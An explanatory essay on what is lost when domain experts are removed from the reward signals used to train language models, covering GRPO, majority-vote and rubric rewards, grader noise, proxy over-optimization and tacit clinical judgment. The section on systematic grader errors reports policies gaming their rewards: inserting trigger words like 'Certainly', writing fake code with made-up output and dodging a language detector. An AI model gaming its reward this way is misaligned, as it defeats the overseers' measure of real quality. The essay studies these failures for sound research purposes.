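# What is lost when domain experts are removed from the reward loop

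## How experts enter a reward, and what removing them means

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to make its answers correct, useful and safe. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

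In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, the reward is based on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Medical and legal questions call for doctors and lawyers, whose time is scarce. Developers therefore compute more and more rewards without them, using an answer key, a program, or a second model that works through a checklist. The policy learns only from what the reward captures, so anything a doctor would have noticed but the substitute misses is lost from training.

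### From a score to a changed model

Take a constructed case. A 70-year-old woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The usual medical advice is no, because ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

- Answer A: No. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach and hinders clotting, so with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Take paracetamol (acetaminophen) at the full packet dose for as long as the knee hurts.
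- Answer B: Yes, a low dose with food for a few days.
- Answer C: Yes. Ibuprofen needs no prescription, so the packet dose is safe.
- Answer D: No, because of the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol will do for a day or two. Is the knee swollen or warm, or was there a fall? On warfarin, a sore knee can be a joint filling with blood.

A reward that pays 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes" gives these answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. To turn such scores into a changed model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. The comparison yields an "advantage" for each answer:

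$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four answers about the knee, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. For each answer, the procedure finds the small change to the policy's parameters that would make the answer more likely, multiplies that change by the advantage, and adds up the results. A step in the direction of this sum makes A and D slightly more likely and B and C slightly less likely. A clip and a penalty keep the step small. The clip removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

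Only score differences within the group matter. If all four answers had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, because it gives extra weight to lopsided groups. A single correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.9, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1.

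A and D receive exactly the same push, although D contains the question that might get her to a hospital in time. A contains dosing advice that a careful doctor would correct, since regular full doses of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. Neither the question nor the dosing advice changed a score, so neither affects how the parameters are updated.

### Five levels of expert involvement

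Rewards differ in how much expert judgment reaches the score, and in when it gets there. Five levels cover most of current practice:

1. Self-agreement: the policy's own majority vote, or its own confidence, supplies the reward.
2. Inherited answers: the reward checks for a match with an exam key or a professional guideline that experts wrote earlier, for some other purpose.
3. Model-written criteria: a model writes a checklist for the question and a model scores the answer against it.
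4. Expert-written criteria: experts write the checklist and a model does the scoring.
5. Expert review: experts rate, correct or audit what the policy actually wrote.

Self-agreement and model-written criteria remove experts entirely. Inherited answers and expert-written criteria move them upstream, so that their judgment enters before the policy has written a word and nobody with their training reads the result. The four answers about the knee would fare like this (all the numbers are illustrative):

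| Source of the reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, if 11 of 16 sampled answers are "yes" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inherited answer, "no" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model-written criteria | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Expert-written criteria | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Expert review, one doctor's rating | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The basic form of self-agreement comes from *TTRL* (2025). The policy answers a question many times, and the procedure treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. If most of the policy's answers to the woman are "yes", training pushes it toward B and C. Drawing more answers makes this worse. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish sampling error, which shrinks quickly as the sample grows, from the policy's systematic error,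 which does not shrink. If the correct answer is "no" and the policy gives it 40% of the time, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time. Without outside supervision, nobody can generally detect this error, because a large majority looks equally reliable whether or not it is correct.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make a good argument for the majority vote in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update sums over a batch of many questions, and they found that a question's own term accounted for less than 1% of the change in that question's output. Wrong labels therefore do lasting harm only if their errors point the same way. The errors did not do so in mathematics, where the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the answer-key update across five models, within measurement error. The batch update still raised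 the expected correct score on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the update's direction intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it.

Training on the answer key still gave better final results on held-out problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect the vote to fail on widely held misconceptions. The belief that drugs sold without a prescription are safe seems to be one of these, and it would bias the answers to many drug questions in the same direction.

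*MedZERO* (2026) applies self-agreement to medicine. One model writes questions with candidate options, another answers each question several times in free text, and a mapper assigns each answer to an option. The reward is agreement with the most common option, plus a bonus for reasoning that retrieved evidence supports, because agreement alone is an unreliable signal for open-ended answers. Without human-annotated training data, average benchmark accuracy rose from 12.9% to 35.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 34.9% to 53.6% for one with 8 billion. Some of that gain is probably from better searching, since the smaller model improved most, from 0% to 42%, on MedBrowseComp, which tests looking things up. For the woman on warfarin, a retrieved entry on drug interactions would count against B and C. Someone with medical training presumably wrote that entry, so the reward still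 depends a little on expert work.

When a reward uses inherited answers, the experts did their thinking before the reward was built. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), for instance, describes a reward for predicting the appropriateness label in the American College of Radiology's guideline on medical imaging. An answer key like this reliably separates A and D from B and C, which is the distinction most likely to keep the woman from harm. But A and D receive the same score because the key contains only a one-word label.

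A checklist can hold more than one word. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each with its own score and weight. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, decides how far an answer meets each criterion. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, introduced, the judge gives each criterion $c_j$ a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

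$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a model writes three criteria for the knee question: the answer warns of bleeding (weight 5), names a safer painkiller (weight 3), and explains how ibuprofen raises the risk (weight 2). Answer A meets all three and scores 1.00. Answer D skips the explanation and scores 0.80. After the group comparison, A's advantage is about 1.2 and D's is about 0.8, so training favors A, which never asks about the knee.

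If a doctor adds a 5-point criterion for asking about swelling, warmth or a fall, A drops to 10 of 15 points and D rises to 13 of 15, so D now ranks above A. The doctor's knowledge has entered the reward without the doctor reading any answers. But A still gets full credit for naming a safer painkiller, because the doctor who wrote that criterion did not foresee an open-ended full dose. Catching that mistake requires expert review, in which a doctor reads the answer itself. This can happen during training, as clinician-in-the-loop feedback on the policy's own outputs, or in an expert audit, where a doctor independently grades a sample that a machine has already scored. Doctors can also disagree, and a second one might well give A a 0.6.

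### From mathematics to medicine and law

The recent wave of automated reward began in subjects where answers are easy to check. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, coding and logic with a verifiable reward, which a fixed check can compute, for example by testing whether the boxed number matches the reference answer or whether the code passes its tests. A second reward, with the same weight, covered formatting. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no human-written reasoning to imitate.

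Most professional questions do not have numerical answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules could check the answers to 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its exam data, but only 45.4% of the questions across many subjects. "Contraindicated" and "she should not take it" can mean the same thing, but if one is the reference answer, exact matching marks the other wrong.

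The conference version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with a generative verifier, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and judges whether that line matches the reference. The reward can be the verdict itself or a "soft" score between 0 and 1, which is the probability the verifier assigns to "correct" divided by the total probability it assigns to both verdicts. The questions come from ExamQA, a Chinese collection of 638,000 college-level exam questions. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer. Basic medicine (9.9%) and law (9.2%) are the largest subjects in the test set.

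Training with the verifier worked better than training with the rule. A 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 15.0% accuracy to 31.2% with the verifier's soft rewards, and to 24.2% with exact matching under the same algorithm. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

Su and colleagues describe this as automating the reward "without costly human annotation". That is true of the training run, and the verifier learned from 160,000 verdicts by a larger model, with no new human labels. But each verdict compares an answer with a reference that a subject expert wrote for an exam, so the annotation was done years earlier and somebody else paid for it. The references are also short, averaging about four words, and Su and colleagues caution that their evidence of high agreement between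 models and people mainly covers such short answers. Over 500 questions, both of the large models they tested as verifiers agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, which include medicine, at 0.73 and 0.77, and higher in the group that includes law, at 0.85 and 0.80. The verifier sees only the last line of an answer, so a warning given earlier in the answer earns no reward.

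Rubrics were the next extension, and they at least cover the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, working from a reference answer, and had a smaller model judge the policy's responses. One prompt concerns a man with severe acid build-up in the blood and asks how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric gives five points for the formula, five for recommending about 150, and fewer for explaining the caution. Because the rubric is still based on the reference answer, a response that argued for another dose would lose the five points for recommending 150, whatever its reasons.

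Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of reward on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. A policy trained on the physicians' criteria scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written criteria scored 35.9% when the model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. Training on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric or reference, gave 23.9%. Much of the experts' contribution in this experiment thus seems to have come through the reference answers, from which a model could write criteria that worked about as well as the physicians' own. However, a model computed these scores by applying the physicians' criteria, so the scores could not show a loss in any quality those criteria omit.

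Newer work tries to do without the reference as well. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good responses from bad, add criteria for what that one overlooked and prune the shallow ones. No expert takes part in the pipeline, but its success is still measured against expert-written rubrics. Its scores align 9% better with the scores from those rubrics than the best rival method's do.

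### Why developers remove experts

The most obvious reason to remove experts is volume. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. At one minute per answer, a doctor working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to grade them all. Few hospitals could spare that much of their doctors' time, and a clinical answer could easily take longer than a minute to grade.

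Hiring more doctors would not fix the timing. The run produced answers in blocks of 8,192 and could not continue until each answer had a score. At a minute per answer, grading one block would take seventeen doctors a full working day, after which the policy changes and a new block needs grading. The old grades are little use for scoring the new policy's answers. Experts write an exam key or a rubric only once, and it stays usable when the policy changes because the machine can apply it to every later answer.

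The price gap is also very large. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging a 50-step run with expert-curated criteria cost about $12 in total, or about a tenth of a cent for each of roughly 12,800 answers, with about seven criteria to check per answer. Judging still takes computing time, but that is falling. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and reached a rubric score of 0.643. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

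Consistent grading matters under GRPO because the method uses only differences in score within a group of answers. If a strict doctor and a lenient doctor each graded part of a group, the difference between their standards would become a training signal. A fixed check applies one standard to all sixteen answers in the group. The standard may be bad, but a developer can inspect it, change it and run the experiment again.

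The most ambitious reason for removing experts is that people may hold the model back. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written reasoning imports human biases and limits a model to the level of its examples, and their mathematics results, well above the average human competitor, support this. The argument applies to experts who supply demonstrations, but much less to a doctor who only grades the policy's outputs. It also depends on having a check that the policy cannot fool. Guo and colleagues found that reward models invite reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to track, and in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 they confined preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps. For tasks with no reliable signal, they went back to human annotation.

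## What errors and omissions in a reward do to the trained model

Whatever replaces the expert in the reward will sometimes be wrong, and different faults affect the policy very differently. A grader's errors are random if it fails good answers and passes bad ones at fixed rates, regardless of any other feature of the question or answer. They are systematic if they depend on some such feature, such as a confident tone or a type of patient. A reward can also omit a quality, in which case every score may be accurate for the qualities it does measure, as with the one-word answer key for the warfarin question.

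### Random errors and the sign of J

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when a noisy grader merely slows training and when it reverses it. Suppose the policy answers one question many times, and a share $p$ of its answers is bad. The grader gives each answer a 1 or a 0. It passes good answers at the true-positive rate, TPR, and bad answers at the false-positive rate, FPR. The difference between the rates is

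$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. J is negative when bad answers pass more often than good ones.

A good answer receives an average reward of TPR, and a bad one receives FPR. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by $J/\sigma$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. The standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = \text{TPR} - Jp$ is the share of all answers that pass.

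To turn this gap into movement, let a single adjustable number $z$ set the share of bad answers, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A sampled bad answer with advantage $A$ moves $z$ by $\eta(1-p)A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a good one moves it by $-\eta pA$. Bad answers make up $p$ of the sample and good ones $1-p$, so the average change in $z$ is $-\eta\,p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With $t$ for training time, this gives

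$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the share of bad answers shrinks when J is above 0, drifts when J is 0, and grows when J is below 0. A smaller positive J only slows the decline, so training takes roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of reward errors by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

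| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts, and a J only slightly below zero nearly eliminated the model's ability. The two rows at 0.3 suggest that passing bad answers does more damage than failing good ones. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to confirm that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy.

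The derivation needs several assumptions. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the grader is equally likely to misjudge every good answer to the question, and equally likely to misjudge every bad one. Steps are small, and groups are large enough that sampled results can be replaced by their averages. The policy must also produce both good and bad answers at the start, since a question it always gets wrong gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. There is also no penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With such a penalty, a positive J lowers the share of bad answers only part of the way from its reference value to zero, and a smaller J lowers it less, so noise reduces final quality as well as slowing training.

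### A good average can hide a group that gets worse

The equation uses each question's own J, but developers usually measure a grader's accuracy over a whole dataset. Suppose a dataset consists of questions about drug doses (the numbers are invented). In 90% of them, the patient has healthy kidneys, and the grader passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.65. In the other 10%, the patient has advanced kidney disease and needs a lower dose. The grader's checklist contains the standard dose, so it passes 90% of bad answers, which give that dose, and 70% of good answers, which reduce it. For these questions, J is −0.20.

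The average J is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × (−0.20), or about 0.57, which suggests a decent grader. Suppose half the answers in each group are bad at the start. By the time the bad share has fallen to 10% among patients with healthy kidneys, the equation gives about 73% among the kidney patients. The overall share of bad answers has dropped from 50% to about 16%, so the run looks successful by overall accuracy. The worsening answers also raise the kidney group's average reward from 0.80 to about 0.85, so the reward doesn't reveal the problem either.

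Regrading a random sample might not reveal the problem either. In 200 answers, half of them bad, the grader would wrongly pass about 36, only 9 of which would concern kidney patients. A doctor who knows that kidney disease changes the dose can see what the 9 have in common, grade that group separately and find the negative J. Someone without that knowledge would probably not recognize the 9 as errors and would have no reason to split the data by kidney function. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.57 more precise.

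However, training on other questions also changes how a real model answers this one, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. The kidney patients could therefore do better than the equation predicts if training on the other 90% taught the model to check kidney function before naming a dose, or worse if it taught the model to give everyone the standard dose.

### How much noise training tolerates

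Experiments on label noise seem to contradict one another. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports one of the more optimistic results. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group, meaning every answer to one question. With 20% of groups inverted, the final test score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run, and with 30% it fell by about 2 points. The estimates are imprecise; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so at 20% the average gradient is still 60% as large as the clean one and points the same way.

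Messier noise did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, and when they flipped 10% of individual test results, it fell to 0.854. They also replaced the tests with model judges, in single runs, and the score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Zhu and Kang (2026) take the opposite view in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported that a mathematics model trained on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang rechecked those labels and found that at least 16% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. When they used only labels that were actually wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with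 correct labels, and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also hand-corrected 600 database-query tasks, 62% of which contained errors, and found that training on the uncorrected versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. None of the algorithmic fixes they tried made up for the errors.

Differences in the type of noise explain most of this conflict, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes, so the policy was already inclined to give those answers and training reinforced them. Errors in a real answer key or judge are probably closer to Zhu and Kang's, at least where the people or models that made the errors tend to make the same mistakes as the policy.

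Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. In another, purely random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, although the theory predicts no gain. Other model families mostly showed no such improvement, and the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Applying a figure like "20% noise is fine" from these studies to medicine or law would therefore be unwise.

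### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. But training can change how often systematic errors occur, so a J measured at the start may not hold later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added systematic errors to a grader for decimal arithmetic, where they could always compute the right answer.

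When the grader wrongly failed correct answers, it mostly just delayed learning, even in an extreme case where it failed everything written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by repeating words. Passing wrong answers did more harm. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy put that word in front of mostly correct arithmetic and then stopped improving. When the trigger was "python", the policy began writing imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

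At the start, ordinary attempts at the sums earned a reward about a fifth of the time, whereas an answer with the trigger always earned one, so the policy had an incentive to use the trigger. As it does so more often, the false-positive rate climbs toward 1 and J falls toward 0, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends largely on how good the answers containing the trigger are, which Egashira and colleagues measured as the average advantage of those answers under a correct grader. Common triggers with a positive average advantage tended to produce plateaus, while common triggers with a negative one produced collapse.

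The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number led to a plateau. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side made strictly fewer errors but gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily in one direction. Using the correct grader on every tenth step was enough to fix the runs that plateaued. The run that collapsed required it on every second step, and even then the policy kept the trigger.

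Natural graders can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which stock openings easily raised a model judge's scores, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". But some systematic errors are harmless because the policy never learns to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied Python tests that passed some incorrect programs. By Gupta and Joshi's account, these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

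### What happens to qualities the reward omits

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied omissions in pay schemes and explained why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when a good measure of output exists. Suppose a worker has two tasks, the employer can measure only one, and working harder on one makes it harder to work on the other. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the other. If the employer needs both, and the worker will do a fair amount of each without a bonus, it can be best to pay no bonus. The argument is weaker if work on one task makes the other easier, or if the employer can give the tasks to different people. For a policy, the closest equivalent to a small bonus is light training, which preserves more of the original model's habits.

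In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a harsher version for an optimizer that keeps optimizing a proxy. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better but uses up limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy increases with some attributes and omits the others. Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

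That alone need not leave the person worse off than before, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which it does. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, an attribute the proxy ignores must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level.

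A toy example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences and its value to the patient is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, where $x$ counts sentences of explanation and $y$ counts questions to the patient. The reward counts only $x$. An answer with two of each has a value of 2.8. Training first fills the unused space with explanation, which raises the value to 4.2 at eight sentences of explanation and two questions. After that, explanation can grow only by replacing questions, and the value falls to 3.2 at ten and zero. The patient is still better off than at the start because $y$ cannot fall below zero. If answers could do worse than ask nothing, for example by giving false reassurance, the loss could be much larger.

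Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies. If the optimizer holds the ignored attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. If a person keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, utility rises as long as each round makes only small changes and wastes nothing. For instance, when an answer has eight sentences of explanation and two questions, another question adds more utility than another sentence of explanation, and an expert reading the answers could switch the reward to questions. The theorems assume that the optimizer can trade every attribute against the others and never stops early. Real training is less thorough, and a policy that gets better at explaining a drug interaction may well get better at asking about it too.

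A quality the reward omits can become less common even when nothing competes with it for space. Rad and colleagues extended their analysis to several kinds of good answer and found that GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start, because the policy samples and reinforces that kind more often. Suppose 60% of the good answers about the sore knee resemble A, which asks nothing, and 40% resemble D, which asks about swelling, and the reward scores them equally. Under their equations, with one kind of bad answer, D's share of the good answers falls to about 31% as bad answers drop from half of the total to a tenth, and it goes to zero with enough training.

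Credit for admitting ignorance may be a real example of something a reward omits. If only correct answers are rewarded, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", though a patient might strongly prefer the admission. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered before reasoning training and 63 after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions both versions attempted stayed at about 17%. However, a version trained only on written examples of reasoning left just 76 unanswered, so the reward cannot explain the whole drop.

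Adding criteria to fix omissions can introduce new problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which a proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate step, and the best policy under that proxy stays at the step forever instead of moving on to the goal. A reward for every question a model asks a patient could have a similar flaw.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

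The classic measurements of a reward failing under pressure come from reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the people, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

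$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalizing divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

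Gao and colleagues also showed that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus such noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the expected true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises. A decline therefore requires another kind of error, which fits the later finding that errors a policy can learn to exploit do the most damage.

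Later work found the same curve in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

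$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Moving the policy further than $\log M$ supports brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. Their gold standard was again a model, so neither set of curves can register the loss of something that the gold model itself does not score.

If the law carries over to expert comparisons, 10,000 of them would support about 89% of the gain that 100,000 would, so the other 90,000 would add little. But there seems to be a minimum useful number, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

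## What experts judge that written criteria leave out

A doctor who sees that a reward doesn't account for a swollen knee can add a criterion for it, and a machine can apply that criterion from then on. This works only if she can put what she noticed into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that people always can, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of faces. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it.

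Tacit judgment is judgment that an expert can exercise reliably but cannot fully state as rules. Calling a judgment tacit therefore requires evidence that it predicts something and that the expert can't fully put it into rules, rather than simply never having written them down. A written checklist is the kind of reward most likely to miss such judgment. A reward model could learn it from an expert's ratings, provided that somebody collects them, much as computers learned to recognize faces very well from labeled photographs instead of descriptions.

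Programmers met this problem in the 1970s, when they began building "expert systems" from specialists' rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, used several hundred if-then rules that its builders had obtained from doctors. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called obtaining such rules the bottleneck in building expert systems. Specialists would state a rule, see it fail on a real case, and only then mention the exception. Randall Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, to make use of this habit. When MYCIN got a case wrong, TEIRESIAS traced the rules responsible and prompted the doctor for a correction. The doctors thus supplied some of their knowledge only when they looked at an actual output.

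Incomplete rules could still perform well. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists rate treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found the treatments chosen by MYCIN's rules acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford faculty members. Ten cases of one disease are a narrow test, but the rules an expert states won't necessarily do worse than the expert, even if the expert can't state every rule clearly.

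### Six kinds of judgment

At least six kinds of judgment are at issue when an expert reads an answer (the cases are constructed):

- Which omission matters. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks about a headache. One answer forgets to recommend rest, and another forgets to ask for a blood pressure reading. Each lacks one item, but a headache late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can kill, so only the missing reading is dangerous.
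- When enough has been asked. A man with crushing chest pain that spreads to his arm needs an ambulance, and almost any further question wastes time. With vague tiredness, ten questions may be too few.
- When the record cannot answer the question. A tenant asks whether she can end her lease early. The lease refers to a side letter about termination, and nobody has attached it. A good lawyer asks for the letter, since a confident answer from the lease alone could be worse than none.
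- When an unexpected answer is defensible. The model solution to a law exam treats an exchange of emails as no contract, and a student argues carefully that it was one. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, explains that German examination law forbids marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Examiners also may not penalize the student again for later steps that look wrong only because of the earlier decision.
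- Which single error sinks the whole. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. An answer that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria but says "daily" scores 0.95.
- When something is wrong before one can say why. A child has a mild fever and a normal examination, and the doctor is still uneasy.

Most of these judgments can become written criteria once somebody has seen the problem. A rubric can heavily penalize daily methotrexate, for example. But there are many drugs and many ways to get each one wrong, and such penalties cover only the errors that the rubric's writer foresaw. The doctor's unease is the hardest judgment to write down, and also the one that researchers have best compared with what later happened to patients.

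### Gut feeling about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analyzed 3,890 consultations in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination, and separately recorded any intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that had not seen these records then used hospital data to decide which children had a serious infection.

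In 3,369 children the clinical impression was reassuring, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the other 3,363 children. The likelihood ratio compares these two rates:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

When a doctor had a gut feeling about a child, the chance of a serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. The feeling was very informative, even though the doctor couldn't justify it. But the estimate rests on two children, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, so further hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have been missed.

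A checklist could include some of the causes of these gut feelings. Parents' concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36, and drowsiness and abnormal breathing also made one more likely. Together, the recorded features accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The rest may be tacit judgment, or chance and differences between doctors. Senior doctors reported gut feelings less often than junior doctors, perhaps because they had learned to include the triggers in their ordinary assessment. Their gut feelings were no more accurate.

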